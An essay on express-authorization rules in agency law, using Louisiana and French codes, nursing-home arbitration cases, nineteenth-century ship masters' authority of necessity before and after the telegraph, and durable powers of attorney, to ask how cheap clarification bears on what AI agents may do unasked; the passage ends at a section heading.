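# How cheap clarification changes the case for express-authorization rules for AI agents

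## Express authorization in private law and the reasons for it

Private law allows one person to sell goods, sign leases or run a bank account for another, with legal effect. Broad authority to manage the other person's affairs is enough for most acts. For certain serious acts, such as giving away property, borrowing money or settling a lawsuit, many legal systems require authorization that names the kind of act. Such rules date back more than two centuries, to a time when a question to someone overseas could take months to answer. An AI agent, which is software that carries out tasks for a user, can send that user a question in seconds. Whether the old rules make sense for AI agents depends on the purpose they served.

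A Louisiana lawsuit over a family's home illustrates one of these rules. In July 1992 Ruby Aucoin signed a document that gave her husband Buford full power to "conduct, manage and transact all of her affairs". On March 25, 1996 Buford gave the home to their son Spencer and Spencer's wife, signing once for himself and once for Ruby. Ruby died seventeen days later, and Buford died that October. Their daughter Sharon sued to annul the gift and won at trial and on appeal.

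Spencer's side had a respectable argument that the document authorized gifts, because it allowed Buford to "sell, transfer, convey" Ruby's property and a standard law dictionary counts giving as a form of transfer. Sharon answered that every power in the document came with a duty to collect something of value in return. In *In Re Succession of Aucoin*, Judge Foil (2000) declined to choose between the two readings. Foil wrote for the court that the legislature had required express authority for gifts in order to end debates like this one, and that reasonable inference could not replace it. Judge Fitzsimmons, concurring, thought that "transfer, convey" would have been enough in so broad a document if the same clause had not also mentioned receiving the price.

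The opinion contains nothing on whether Ruby wanted Spencer to have the house, or whether Buford asked her. Her spoken consent would not have made the gift valid, because Louisiana requires a notarial act for a gift of land or buildings, and an authorization to make such a gift must take the same form.

### What an agent may do without asking

In legal terms, Ruby was the principal, the person for whom someone else acts, and Buford was her agent. Her document was a general grant, which gives broad authority without naming particular acts. In an express grant, the principal explicitly authorizes a particular kind of act. Under an express-grant rule, nobody may infer authority for a listed act from a general grant.

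Outside such rules, inference normally settles what an agent may do. The usual American reference is the Third Restatement of Agency, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often cite it but are not bound by it. Under section 2.01, reprinted in *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority when, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wishes the act. Section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2024), extends this to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand them. In the casebook's example, a driver sent across the country with a package may buy gasoline on the principal's account, but not a gaming system.

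The words "at the time" mean that an agent who learns something new between the instruction and the act has to take it into account. Deborah DeMott, the Duke law professor who was the Restatement's reporter (its lead drafter), describes the agent as an extension of the principal rather than a substitute. She writes in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) that the principal can send new instructions at any point, and that the agent must read the old ones in light of the principal's present wishes. Asking the principal a question is therefore a natural part of the relationship, even where no rule requires it.

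The Restatement has no list of acts that always need an express grant. It has a comment, comment h to section 2.02, on acts with grave consequences for the principal. Kentucky's Supreme Court quoted much of it in 2012, in *Ping v. Beverly Enterprises, Inc*, on FindLaw. Three types of act should make a reasonable agent doubt that the principal meant to authorize them, even under a grant that leaves room for discretion:

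- crimes and torts (civil wrongs);
- acts that offer the principal no prospect of economic advantage, which would seem to cover Buford's gift;
- acts whose legal consequences are "significant and separate from the transaction specifically directed by the principal".

The comment's examples of the last of these are pledging the principal's property as security and signing a document that concedes a lawsuit in advance. The agent should consider whether someone in the principal's situation would be likely to anticipate such an act. The agent is still inferring whether it has authority, but the inference is weighted against finding it.

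In *Ping*, Alma Duncan had given her daughter a general power of attorney (a written grant of authority) covering property, money and medical care. After Duncan had a stroke, her daughter moved her to a nursing home and signed the admission papers without reading them. They included an optional arbitration agreement, which gave up the right to sue in court. The court placed that waiver in the comment's last category and held that authority for it "is not to be inferred lightly".

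Nebraska's Supreme Court reached the same result in a case where the principal was mentally competent. Manda Baker spoke little English, and for years her son Frank Koricic had explained documents to her before signing them on her behalf. When he took her to a nursing home, she stayed in her room while he signed the papers in the office, and he discussed none of them with her. The court held, in the opinion that Open Casebook reprints, that he had authority to sign the required admission papers but not the optional arbitration agreement. Both courts refused to infer authority, although the principal in the other case could not have answered a question and Frank could have walked back to his mother's room to ask her. Both decisions depended on how far the act was from the agent's task, not on how hard it was to ask.

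Courts have disagreed about how to apply this kind of standard. In *Ping*, the Kentucky Supreme Court acknowledged that a New Mexico appeals court had held that a health-care agent's authority did extend to an optional arbitration agreement. The Kentucky court later hardened its own position into a "clear statement rule", under which an agent could not agree to arbitrate future disputes unless the power of attorney clearly said so. The US Supreme Court struck that rule down in 2017 because federal law forbids states to treat arbitration agreements worse than other contracts. It objected to Kentucky's singling out of arbitration and left open whether a state may require express grants of authority more generally.

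### The civil-law list

Civil-law systems tend to specify in advance which acts need express authorization. In France a mandate, the contract by which one person empowers another to act, covers only "acts of administration" if its terms are general. It must be express to cover selling or mortgaging property or "some other act of ownership", in the translation of the Petroff Law Firm's *Article 1988 of the French Civil Code*. The French original of 1804, reproduced in Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023), has the same two sentences. A newer provision, in the Petroff Law Firm's *Article 1155 of the French Civil Code*, likewise limits any representative whose power is stated in general terms to acts that conserve or administer.

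Louisiana, whose private law comes partly from French law, has a longer list. The code articles hosted by LSU let a principal confer general authority to do "whatever is appropriate under the circumstances", and the agent may also do whatever is incidental to the task. But Justia's *Art. 2996. Authority to alienate, acquire, encumber, or lease* (2021) requires an express grant for each act in its title. The Louisiana Legislature's *Art. 2997. Express authority required* adds seven more headings: gifts, inheritances, loans and debts, promissory notes, settlements and arbitration, health care, and cutting the principal off from relatives or close friends. Article 2997 had six headings when the Aucoin case reached the appeal court in 2000.

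An express grant can be general. Under article 2996 it need not describe the property or its location, so a single sentence allowing the agent to sell any of the principal's land would be enough. An express-grant rule therefore ensures that the principal has addressed the kind of act, but not that the principal has thought about the sale that eventually takes place.

### Five reasons for requiring an express grant

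Statutes seldom include the reasons for their rules. At least five reasons for requiring express authorization appear in the cases and commentary, and making it easier to ask for clarification affects them quite differently.

One reason for requiring express authorization is that the agent may guess wrong. Suppose the agent believes there is a probability *p* that the principal wants an act. The principal gains *G* from the act if it is wanted and loses *L* if it is not, and asking costs *c*. On average, acting on the guess is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, holding back is worth nothing, and asking first is worth *pG* − *c*. So asking beats guessing when *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*L*, and it beats holding back when *c* is less than *pG*. If an agent is 95% sure that the principal wants to sell a house, and a mistake would cost $300,000, it should ask rather than guess as long as asking costs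 less than $15,000. If a mistake would cost $10, the limit at the same confidence is 50 cents.

When asking the principal a question meant months of delay, *c* could exceed both limits, and the agent had to guess or do nothing. An express-grant rule required the agent to do nothing. Good opportunities lapsed as a result, and the law made an exception for emergencies in which the agent could not reach the principal. As *c* approaches zero, the dilemma mostly disappears. A duty to ask when in doubt then achieves nearly everything that a flat ban on inference did, so this reason for the rule clearly depends on consultation being slow. The arithmetic assumes, however, that the principal's answer is good.

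Some acts are serious enough that the law wants the principal to stop and think, and formalities such as Louisiana's notarial act force a pause. The value of that pause has little to do with how long a message takes to arrive. Faster questions may even discourage deliberation, because a principal can answer in a second without considering anything. The arbitration agreement in *Ping* carried a warning in bold capitals that the signer was giving up the right to a judge and jury, and the daughter signed it without reading it. She was the agent, not the principal, but nothing suggests that principals read such papers more closely.

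Another reason for requiring express authorization is the need for a record. Under the "equal dignity" principle in American law, if a transaction requires a signed writing, the agent's authority to enter into it does too, as DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules of private law, does not require authority to take any particular form, but it points out in a comment on its rule that written authority gives the principal, agent and third parties clear evidence of what the agent may do.

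A 2012 Louisiana Court of Appeal opinion shows what can happen without such evidence. A son who held his mother's power of attorney had moved large sums to himself and his family. He testified that she had orally given him $400,000 to $500,000 on the understanding that he would care for her at his home. The trial court found that the power of attorney did not expressly allow him to make gifts to himself and that he had not proved she intended any, and it ordered him to return $856,968. He may have been telling the truth, but she had died by the time he testified. By his own account they had discussed the gift, so a faster way of reaching her would have helped him only if it left a record. Electronic messages usually do leave one, which makes this requirement easier to meet, but it is still just as necessary.

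The same case illustrates the danger that an agent will favour itself. In Louisiana, self-dealing requires express authority, which must be specific and in writing if the transaction involves a sale of land or buildings (Louisiana Court of Appeal, 2022). The Restatement imposes similar limits through the duty of loyalty. Agents may not take benefits from third parties through their position, deal with the principal as an adverse party, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property for their own ends. Under section 8.06, the principal's consent lifts these prohibitions only if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses every material fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The agent need not disclose facts that the principal already knows or does not wish to know.

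Those conditions exist because the agent who wants the benefit is often also the one who frames the question. Easier consultation does not change that. A disloyal agent with a telephone can choose not to call the principal, or can call and describe the transaction misleadingly. An express-grant rule at least removes the excuse that the agent thought the principal would not mind.

Finally, third parties such as buyers and banks deal with the agent but cannot hear what the agent and principal say to each other. The doctrine of apparent authority protects them when the principal's own words or conduct led them to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. It did not protect the nursing homes in Kentucky and Nebraska, because neither principal had done anything to suggest that her child could sign away her right to sue. A written express grant lets third parties read what the agent is authorized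 to do. Easier communication helps a little, because a third party on the spot can also ask the principal for confirmation, as Rasmusen (2003) points out in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, although a quick reply is useful to a bank only if the bank can hold the principal to it.

The Petroff Law Firm's *Article 1158 of the French Civil Code* describes a procedure for third parties who doubt a contractual representative's authority. They may write to the principal and ask for confirmation within a reasonable period. The letter must state that the representative will be considered authorized if the principal doesn't reply in time. Silence therefore counts as authorization, whereas an express-grant rule treats it as a lack of authorization. Either rule gives third parties certainty, but they would still need to know which one applied, even if communication were faster.

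### Consent before, during and after the act

A principal can satisfy an express-grant rule with an advance grant or with approval at the time. An advance grant is an express grant made before the occasion for the act arises, such as a power of attorney that allows the agent to make gifts. Approval at the time is consent to one specific act when the agent is about to do it. Section 8.06 of the Restatement allows both for conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. The principal may consent to a specific transaction, or to transactions of a specified type that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course.

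Most of agency law relies on consent given in advance. DeMott describes the principal's consent to being represented as "an advance expression of the principal's will", as opposed to consent to each transaction. This consent continues to bind the principal to later dealings within its scope, even ones the principal would by then prefer to avoid. Consent to disloyal conduct must be more specific. DeMott compares it to consent to an intentional tort, which is effective only if the person was actually willing for that conduct to occur.

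Consent given in advance and consent given at the time of a transaction have different weaknesses. Someone who makes an advance grant can take time over it, with a lawyer's help and no transaction waiting, but does not yet know the circumstances in which the agent will use it. In a case before the Louisiana Court of Appeal (2015), Barbara Forney had given her son Riley a power of attorney that, as the trial court read it, expressly authorized him to donate her property to anyone and to contract with himself. Her other children alleged that he had used it to give himself everything she owned, leaving her with nothing to live on. The Louisiana Court of Appeal found no error in the judgment for Riley. Applying the express-grant rule in that case meant only checking that the document contained the authorizing words. If Riley had needed approval at the time, Barbara could have refused the particular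 gift, but she would have had to judge it on his description, perhaps with him in the room.

When an AI agent can easily check with its principal, getting approval at the time of the act takes less effort, while writing a careful advance grant takes about as much as before. Principals therefore have a reason to replace advance grants with approval at the time. Whether that approval is as good depends on which of the five reasons explains why the act requires express authorization.

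A principal can also consent afterwards, by ratifying an act that was unauthorized when the agent did it. In Rasmusen's example, a flour salesman promises, without authority, to sell a customer eggs, and his employer approves the deal on hearing of it. Under section 4.06 of the Restatement, ratification does not bind a principal who did not know the material facts and was unaware of not knowing them. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes how a federal appeals court applied a test of this kind to a company whose agent had broken telephone marketing law. The company was not responsible for the agent's acts, because it did not know of the violation and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

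Because ratification requires knowledge, a principal cannot easily ratify everything in advance. Ruby Aucoin's 1992 document stated that she confirmed and ratified all of Buford's actions, but she could not have known about the gift of the house, which had not yet been made. Spencer's side relied on that statement without success, although the court did not discuss it separately.

### Distance and clarification

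DeMott has observed that many older agency cases involve distant principals, and that modern technology does not guarantee clarification. The nursing-home cases suggest several reasons. An agent asks only after noticing that there is something to ask, and neither Alma Duncan's daughter nor Frank Koricic had read the relevant page. A principal may be unable to answer, as Duncan was after her stroke, or may need the agent's help to understand the question, as Manda Baker did. Section 8.06 also allows for a principal who does not wish to know the facts. People appoint agents partly to avoid having to think about things, and they delegate little if they must approve every step.

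Distance still matters. If the agent has noticed the problem and the principal is willing and able to answer, a fast channel removes most of the need to guess. For many everyday acts, the risk of a wrong guess may have been the only good reason to require an express grant. It was clearly not the only good reason to require one for gifts of houses or for self-dealing. How much of the case for express-grant rules remains, and for which acts, when an agent can ask its principal any question within seconds?

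## Ships' masters before and after the telegraph

The closest historical test of that question comes from ships' masters. A master, the captain to whom the owners entrusted a vessel and its cargo, sometimes had to decide in a foreign port whether to sell or pledge property belonging to people he could not reach. In 1801 he might wait months for the owners' answer to a question, but by 1900 he could cable them. Throughout the century, judges ruled on what masters had done without asking.

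### Authority of necessity

A master's general authority did not extend to selling the ship or cargo, or to pledging them for a loan. The U.S. Supreme Court recalled in *The Amelie* (1867) that courts had once held that a master could never sell his ship without the owner's express authority. By 1867, American and English judges had long allowed an exception for actual necessity.

Borrowing raised the same problem. A master who needed money for repairs could sign a bottomry bond, which gave the lender a claim on the ship, the freight (the charge for carrying the cargo) and sometimes the cargo itself. The borrower owed nothing if the ship was lost on the voyage, so interest was high.

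The leading judgment on pledging cargo is *The Gratitudine*, which Sir William Scott gave in the High Court of Admiralty in London in 1801. The cargo's owners had engaged the master only to carry it, so his power to pledge it to pay for repairs to someone else's ship was doubtful. Scott held that he could pledge it if circumstances forced the decision on him and the cargo's owners stood to benefit. He based the power on "the prospect of the benefit to the proprietor", in a passage that Chief Justice Waite later quoted in *The Julia Blake* (1883). One of Scott's illustrations was a ship driven into port with a perishable cargo and no means of communicating with the cargo's owner. The master had to decide whether to sell the cargo or let it rot, because nobody else could.

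Lawyers call this power authority of necessity. It lets an agent who cannot consult the principal act without instructions in an emergency. Lord Mansfield had earlier described it very broadly. The New York Court of Chancery reported in *Searle v. Scovell* (1819) that, in his view, a captain forced into an intermediate port could do whatever was right and fit, "as if it were his own ship and cargo".

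Later judges were more suspicious, and they came to require that a sale be necessary, that the captain act in good faith, and that he consult the owner first if practicable. Judge Mullin listed these three conditions for New York's highest court in *Butler v. Murray* (1864), a dispute over worm-eaten hides that a captain had sold at Cartagena.

In *The Amelie*, Justice Davis defined necessity as a situation in which "nothing better can be done for the owner". He also required good faith, because the master's power to sell was easy to abuse. The buyer had to prove both or risk losing the ship.

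The third condition set no fixed distance or number of days. The brig *Sarah Ann* ran aground on Nantucket in March 1828. After several failed attempts to haul her off, the master auctioned the hull for $127 and the spars, sails and rigging for $422.40. The insurers, in Boston, argued that he should have written to them first, since the mail would have brought him orders in two days. They had sent an agent with an offer to pay all expenses, but he arrived after the sale. In *The Sarah Ann* (1839), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the sale. The test was whether the owners or insurers could learn of the ship's situation by ordinary means in time to direct the master before she would probably be lost. According to the evidence, ships stranded on that beach were lost five times as often as they were saved, so even two days could be too long.

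In *The Amelie* the wait would have been much longer, and the danger was less immediate. Lightning and rough seas had disabled the ship, whose owners were in Amsterdam, on her way from Surinam to Boston. Three successive panels of surveyors examined her at Port-au-Prince. The last concluded that the port lacked the docks and carpenters to repair her properly, and that repairs would cost more than she would be worth. The master sold her at auction for $407 in gold. The buyer patched her up for about $1,700 and sent her on to Boston, and she later sailed from there to England with a full cargo.

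Counsel for a Boston merchant with goods on board argued that the ship had been lying in a safe harbour and that steamers could have brought instructions from Amsterdam in less than thirty days. Davis agreed that a master must consult the owners if he can do so within a reasonable time. But he thought this master had no real alternative to selling the ship, because he was far from home, had no direct means of communication and had reason to fear that worms would destroy the hull. The ship later made more voyages, but Davis judged the master on what was known at the time of the sale. Masters who had to act alone were also hard to supervise, and this one had sold some of the merchant's goods for $2,441 and never accounted for the money.

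### Within reach of the wire

The duty to consult was thus older than the telegraph. What changed was how often a master could plausibly say that consulting was impossible.

In August 1860 the schooner *Convoy* brought wheat to Port Colborne on Lake Erie and found thirteen vessels ahead of her at the only grain elevator. The master left after a day, stored the wheat in Buffalo and sailed for Chicago. The schooner's owner then telegraphed the consignees, the firm waiting for the wheat in Oswego, New York, to demand payment. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the demand in *The Convoy's Wheat* (1865). It held that the master should have waited his turn, which would have come on September 4, and that he had failed in his duty by not using the telegraph line between Port Colborne and Oswego to report the difficulty and get instructions. The case was not strictly about authority of necessity, because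 nobody had sold or pledged anything, but the court already expected a competent master to send a telegram.

English judges were moving in the same direction. In *The Hamburg* (1864), the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal in admiralty cases, held that before pledging cargo, a master must at least try to consult its owners if he could reasonably expect an answer in a convenient time. It reasoned that the law gave the master authority because the owners had no means of expressing their wishes. If they could give their own orders, he did not become their agent for this purpose. The Privy Council saw nothing new in this doctrine and traced it to Scott. The admiralty judge Sir Robert Phillimore was probably more candid in 1873 when he wrote that the English courts had "slowly but steadily arrived" at it.

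Judges remained fairly generous about what counted as necessity. In *Australasian Steam Navigation Co v Morse*, another Privy Council decision, Sir Montague Smith held in 1872 that when a person had to act for someone else in an emergency, the course that would appear best to a wise and prudent man was necessary "in a mercantile sense". This test allowed for honest mistakes about the danger, but it gave little protection to a master who did not bother to ask, since a prudent man with a telegraph office nearby would normally use it. An American judge later cited *Morse* among the English authorities that made notice to the owner essential where notice was easy.

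Six years later a federal judge applied the three conditions to the Great Lakes in *The Bridgewater*, District Court, E.D. Michigan (1878). The schooner had run aground near the Straits of Mackinac in November 1876 with 36,000 bushels of wheat. The next morning the master sent his second mate about twenty-four miles to the telegraph office at Mackinaw to order a tug, apparently without telling him to wire the owner or anyone with an interest in the cargo. The master then sold wheat from the stranded ship. One buyer, Dingman, paid about ten cents a bushel for wheat that would have fetched fifty or sixty within twenty-five miles. The judge set aside that sale. He doubted that a master on the lakes could ever be justified in selling a ship without direct instructions, because voyages were short, there were many harbours and the telegraph was available. He thought a sale of cargo might be valid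 in some rare case where the only alternative was to throw it overboard and there was no time to reach the owner.

*The Bridgewater* is weaker evidence about the telegraph than these remarks suggest. The master had made no effort to store the wheat or move it to another vessel, had proposed a corrupt bargain to a second buyer, and absconded with the money. The sale would have failed for lack of necessity or good faith even if no telegraph had been within reach.

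The *Julia Blake* provides a better test, because the same loan bound the ship's owner but not the cargo's owners. The British brigantine lost its masts while carrying rosewood from Rio de Janeiro to New York, and reached St. Thomas, in the Caribbean, on May 27, 1876. Two days later the master cabled the ship's owner, Peter Blake, in Nova Scotia. Blake eventually wrote back that the agents at St. Thomas should secure their costs by a bottomry bond. Nobody asked the cargo's main owners, a Philadelphia firm named in the master's sailing instructions, and they learned of the accident from a newspaper. In July the master borrowed $11,600 at 14% and pledged the ship, freight and cargo. The ship and freight brought in only about $3,500, so the lender, the Bank of St. Thomas, tried to recover the rest from the rosewood, which was worth about $18,000.

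The findings in *The Julia Blake*, Circuit Court, S.D. New York (1879), include unusual detail about what asking would have cost. St. Thomas had a telegraph connection to New York throughout the ship's stay. A cable to the man who had shipped the cargo from Rio had to go through New York, London, Lisbon and Pernambuco, at about $5.25 in gold a word. After the line broke on July 21, a message from New York took about five days to reach Rio. The agents at St. Thomas had instead written to him on June 1. Their letter arrived on July 13, and his answer reached St. Thomas after the ship had left.

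Cabling thirty words each way to Rio would have cost about $315. The cargo's owners stood to lose roughly $8,100, before interest. By the arithmetic in the previous section, even this roundabout cable was worth sending unless the master was more than 96% sure that they would agree. He had no grounds to be that sure, because the wood would have kept for months in storage and another ship could have taken it to New York for $1,000 to $1,500. A cable to Philadelphia would have cost far less.

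The bond was good against the ship and freight, because Blake had received notice and consented, but void against the cargo. Circuit Judge Blatchford reviewed nine English decisions from 1801 to 1877 and adopted their rule, along with the English view of what the master's message had to contain. The master had to state that he needed to pledge the property, so that the owner knew what was about to happen. A report of damage and expensive repairs was not enough. Neither the letter of June 1 nor the newspaper item included the required statement.

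The Supreme Court affirmed the result in 1883 but left open whether the strict English rule applied in the United States. The bond failed even under the most liberal rule available, because a cheaper ship could have done as much for the cargo as the loan did. "Necessity develops his authority and limits his powers," Waite wrote of the master. Waite also relied on the telegraph, since communication with Rio had been practicable for nearly two months before the master advertised for the loan, but his opinion rests at least as heavily on the absence of any benefit to the cargo.

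By 1885 a master's failure to ask the owner about a loan could be enough to void the bond securing it, even if the two were in contact. In *The Giulio*, District Court, E.D. New York (1885), the master of a bark had borrowed at Tarragona, Spain, on the security of ship and freight. He could have reached the owner by telegraph, or by letter in five days. The two were in touch while the ship was in port, but the master never mentioned the loan. The court held the bond void as to both ship and freight.

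### When the owner does not answer

A master whose telegram got no reply within a week might wonder whether the owner was leaving the matter to him. This problem had hardly arisen with slow mail, because nobody could conclude anything when a letter to Amsterdam went unanswered for a week.

*Astsrup v. Lewy* (1884), decided by Judge Brown of the federal trial court in New York, involved an unanswered message. A bark carrying iron rails and rags from Libau, on the Baltic, to New York sprang a leak and put into Cowes, in the south of England. Surveyors condemned many of the rags, some of which were smouldering, and the master sold them at auction. The ship lay in port for several weeks, and a letter from Cowes would have reached Libau in three days, a telegram within twenty-four hours. Brown had no doubt that the master had a duty to communicate with the shipper before selling. He wrote that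 where the owner could easily give directions, there was neither necessity nor authority for the master to act alone.

A remark at the end of a deposition helped to save the sale. The consul at Cowes, who had advised on the surveys and the sale, volunteered that his firm and the captain had both communicated with the shipper at Libau and received no answer. He did not say when, or what the message contained, but Brown accepted his remark as sufficient evidence that the master had met his obligation. The consul was a disinterested official who evidently knew the English rule, and in more than a year the shipper had produced no evidence that the message never came. The ship was still liable for damage from the leak, which Brown blamed on bad loading.

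Nineteen years later a federal appeals court took a stricter view of owners' silence. The Russian ship *Yarkand* ran aground at night on the Gulf coast between Pensacola and Mobile Bay at the end of 1900. The master cabled the owners on December 31. With the Russian vice consul's help, he assembled a board of surveyors, who found the ship almost broadside to the beach, leaning heavily, with the tide rising and falling inside her. They thought the danger called for immediate action and that rescuing her would cost too much. They valued her as she lay at $1,500 and advised a sale. On the afternoon of January 4, having received no reply, the master sold her for $1,600. The buyer refloated and repaired her, and the insurers sued to get her back.

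The owners had not answered because they had abandoned the ship to the insurers as soon as they learned of the stranding, and the insurers sent no instructions either. The trial judge thought this helped the buyer, because a master who had given notice and could not find out the owners' wishes within a reasonable time could act on the emergency as it appeared to him.

Writing for the appeals court in *The Yarkand*, Meek (1903) rejected that reasoning and held that the owners' or insurers' failure to reply within a reasonable time did not "enlarge the authority of the master". A contrary ruling would have weakened the law's tendency to keep the master's power of sale within the narrowest limits. Meek added that if there had been time to cable the actual offer of $1,600, the master would have had a duty to do so, even though his earlier report of the stranding had gone unanswered.

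The court still upheld the sale. On the facts found at trial, the danger was so great and immediate that the master could not safely delay the sale to put the offer to the owners. The ship's survival proved his judgment wrong but did not invalidate the sale. Some witnesses testified that the ship was in no immediate danger, and Meek suspected that its survival had made them more certain.

Both sales stood, and neither judge held that an owner who fails to answer has consented. The judges differed on what the duty to consult required when the owner did not answer. For Brown, proof of an unanswered message satisfied the duty, so the shipper could no longer object that the master had not asked. For Meek, the duty continued until the emergency left no time to perform it. Under Meek's rule, the master in *Astsrup* would probably have needed to show that he had told the shipper about the auction,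 or that the rags could not wait.

That caution was reasonable, because silence did not always reveal what an owner thought of the proposed act. Peter Blake had also left a cable unanswered, and the agents at St. Thomas wrote to him that the master had taken his silence to mean he wanted the usual procedure followed. When Blake finally replied, he explained that he had not known whom to write to, because someone else had been giving him a different agent's name. "This is a thing I never had to do before," he added. The *Yarkand*'s owners were silent because they considered the ship somebody else's problem.

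An unanswered question does not change the agent's authority, and the agent must compare the harm of waiting with the harm of acting wrongly. Faster communication makes this comparison easier in one respect, because the agent can ask again. The same principle could apply to an AI agent whose user has gone to lunch. If waiting for the user to return will do no harm, the lack of an answer is no reason to go ahead.

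### Tomatoes, salvage and a rule in the other direction

English courts also applied the duty to consult to carriers on land. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), storms and then a railway strike delayed a consignment of tomatoes on its way from Jersey to London. The railway company found the tomatoes going bad at Weymouth and sold them locally without contacting the owner. The Court of Appeal held the company liable, even though the goods really were perishing, because it could have asked him for instructions.

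The same condition caused trouble for salvors, who rescue ships and cargo in danger for a reward. In *The Choko Star* (1990), a ship leaving Argentina grounded in a river, and the master hired salvors on behalf of both the shipowner and the cargo owners. After the rescue, the cargo owners refused to pay under the contract, arguing that the master could have asked for their instructions. The salvors replied that a master had implied authority to sign such a contract for the cargo owners even without meeting the conditions for authority of necessity. The Court of Appeal held that a master might have that implied authority from the shipowner, who had appointed him, but could bind the cargo owners only if he could not practicably consult them.

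An international conference had already agreed on the opposite rule. Article 6(2) of the 1989 Salvage Convention gives the master authority to make salvage contracts for the shipowner, and gives either the master or the shipowner authority to make them for the owners of property on board. Nobody has to prove that the cargo owners were out of reach. The convention came into force in 1996, and Britain had adopted its rules the year before. The law therefore stopped requiring masters to contact cargo owners before making these contracts, even though they could by then telephone almost anywhere.

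The number of cargo owners explains part of this. One Philadelphia firm was entitled to receive all the rosewood on the *Julia Blake*, so a single telegram would have been enough. A modern container ship may carry goods for hundreds of owners, and the master may not know who they are because traders can sell goods while they are at sea. If there are 500 owners and each has a 99% chance of answering in time, the chance that all of them do is less than 1%. The salvor also can't act only for the owners who say yes, because the ship has to be pulled off the sandbank as a whole.

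The number of cargo owners does not fully explain the rule, because the convention applies it equally to a ship full of soybeans that all belong to one company reachable by telephone. A salvor deciding whether to send a tug needs to know at once that the contract will bind everybody, and delay can turn a grounding into an oil spill, which was a major concern for the drafters.

Owners are also very likely to want salvage. The convention caps the reward at the value of the property saved, and article 7 allows a court to annul or change a contract if someone agreed to unfair terms under the pressure of danger, or if the payment is far too high for the services. In the earlier arithmetic, this means that the agent is rarely wrong about the principal's wishes and the loss from a mistake is limited, so even a question that is very easy to ask may not be worth the delay. None of this is true of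 selling the cargo, and article 6(2) does not cover sales.

### How much the telegraph explains

In *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity*, Tim Vollans, a law lecturer at Coventry University, argues that the main obstacle to using the doctrine today is its strict and narrow test of necessity, rather than mobile phones and email. He also points out that a buyer or salvor can rely on the doctrine only if all its conditions are met, but cannot know whether the agent could have obtained instructions and cannot simply take the agent's word for it. The convention removes this problem for salvage by making it irrelevant whether the agent could have obtained them.

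Several cases support his main argument. In *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock* (1924), London fur dealers sold skins they were holding for a customer in Bucharest, whom they could not consult because of the First World War. They still lost the case, in part because the skins would have kept in storage. In *Munro v Willmott* (1949), a man tried and failed to contact the owner of a car that had stood in his yard for years, and then sold it. He also lost, because there was no emergency. *The Bridgewater* and the Supreme Court's decision in *The Julia Blake* fit his account too.

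However, the two conditions are harder to separate than the argument assumes. Many judges thought that being able to ask was one thing that made acting alone unnecessary. Meek quoted a Massachusetts judge who held that if the property would keep until the owners could decide for themselves, "the necessity to act for them would cease". On this view, faster messages make a test of necessity stricter even if its wording stays the same. *Springer* and *The Giulio* are difficult to explain in any other way. The tomatoes could not wait for long, and the *Giulio*'s bond failed because nobody had asked the owner about it.

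Reported cases are also an imperfect record of what masters did. A master who cabled the owners and followed their reply left few grounds for a lawsuit, so the telegraph's largest effect may barely appear in the law reports. Steamships probably reduced the need to act alone as well.

Even allowing for that, it is clear enough that the telegraph made judges less willing to infer what an owner wanted. They had let masters sell and pledge other people's property because someone had to decide and an owner months away could not. Once a master could ask the owner by telegram, most of that justification disappeared, and the courts went back to requiring the owner's actual consent.

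## Powers of attorney for people who can no longer be asked

Once the telegraph reached a port, a ship's master there could usually ask the owners what they wanted, but a principal with advanced dementia cannot give a useful answer however fast the question arrives. Under the common law, an agent's actual authority ended when the principal lost mental capacity, according to Hook and Johnson's *The Virginia Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2009). After that, only a guardian or conservator, appointed by a court to manage the principal's affairs, could act. The court proceedings were cumbersome and expensive, according to *The Durable Power of Attorney Applications and Limitations* (1991).

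### Authority that outlasts the principal's judgment

Virginia was the first state to change this. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to provide for the continuation of certain agency powers* (1954), an agent's authority survived the principal's incapacity if the document granting it showed that the principal intended it to. Lawyers call such a document a durable power of attorney. If a court later appointed a guardian, the agent had to account to the guardian, who could revoke the agent's authority as the principal could have.

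The idea spread through the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body of lawyers, judges and legislators whom the states appoint to draft model statutes. It proposed a version for small estates in 1964 that required a judge's approval, dropped that requirement in 1969, and issued a separate durable power act in 1979. Every state eventually passed such a law, according to Linda Whitton's *Crossing State Lines with Durable Powers* (2003). Whitton, a law professor at Valparaiso University, was the reporter for the committee that revised the 1979 act. The conference's revised act, the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), makes every power of attorney durable unless the document states otherwise. Virginia adopted that default in the Code of Virginia's *Power of attorney is durable* (2010), reversing its own rule of 1954.

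Durable powers solved the problem of cost, but they left some agents unmonitored. Whitton (2007), in *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship*, points out that durable power statutes generally provide for no monitoring except by the principal. A principal who loses capacity can no longer answer the agent's questions or check the agent's work.

How often agents abuse this position is unclear. Whitton cites a national survey in which 62% of responding lawyers thought misuse occurred in 1% or fewer of the cases they knew about. But victims often do not report abuse, and lawyers may never hear about documents signed without legal help. When abuse occurs, principals commonly lose their homes or life savings.

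The 2006 Act defines incapacity as an inability to manage property or business affairs for one of two kinds of reason. The first is an impairment in the ability to take in and evaluate information, or to make or communicate decisions, "even with the use of technological assistance". A paralysed man who can direct his affairs through a speech device therefore has capacity, but a device can't restore capacity to someone who can no longer weigh a decision. The second is absence, which means that the principal is missing, detained, or outside the United States and unable to return. Hook and Johnson explain that Virginia left detention out of its version because a convicted felon there normally keeps authority over his own property.

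A principal can postpone the agent's authority until incapacity begins, but most seem not to. In a survey the commissioners cited, 61% of lawyers reported that their clients preferred powers that took effect immediately, and 23% reported the opposite. The same document therefore often applies for years while the agent can still phone the principal, and continues to apply after the principal can no longer give a useful answer.

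### How gifts and similar acts came to need an express grant

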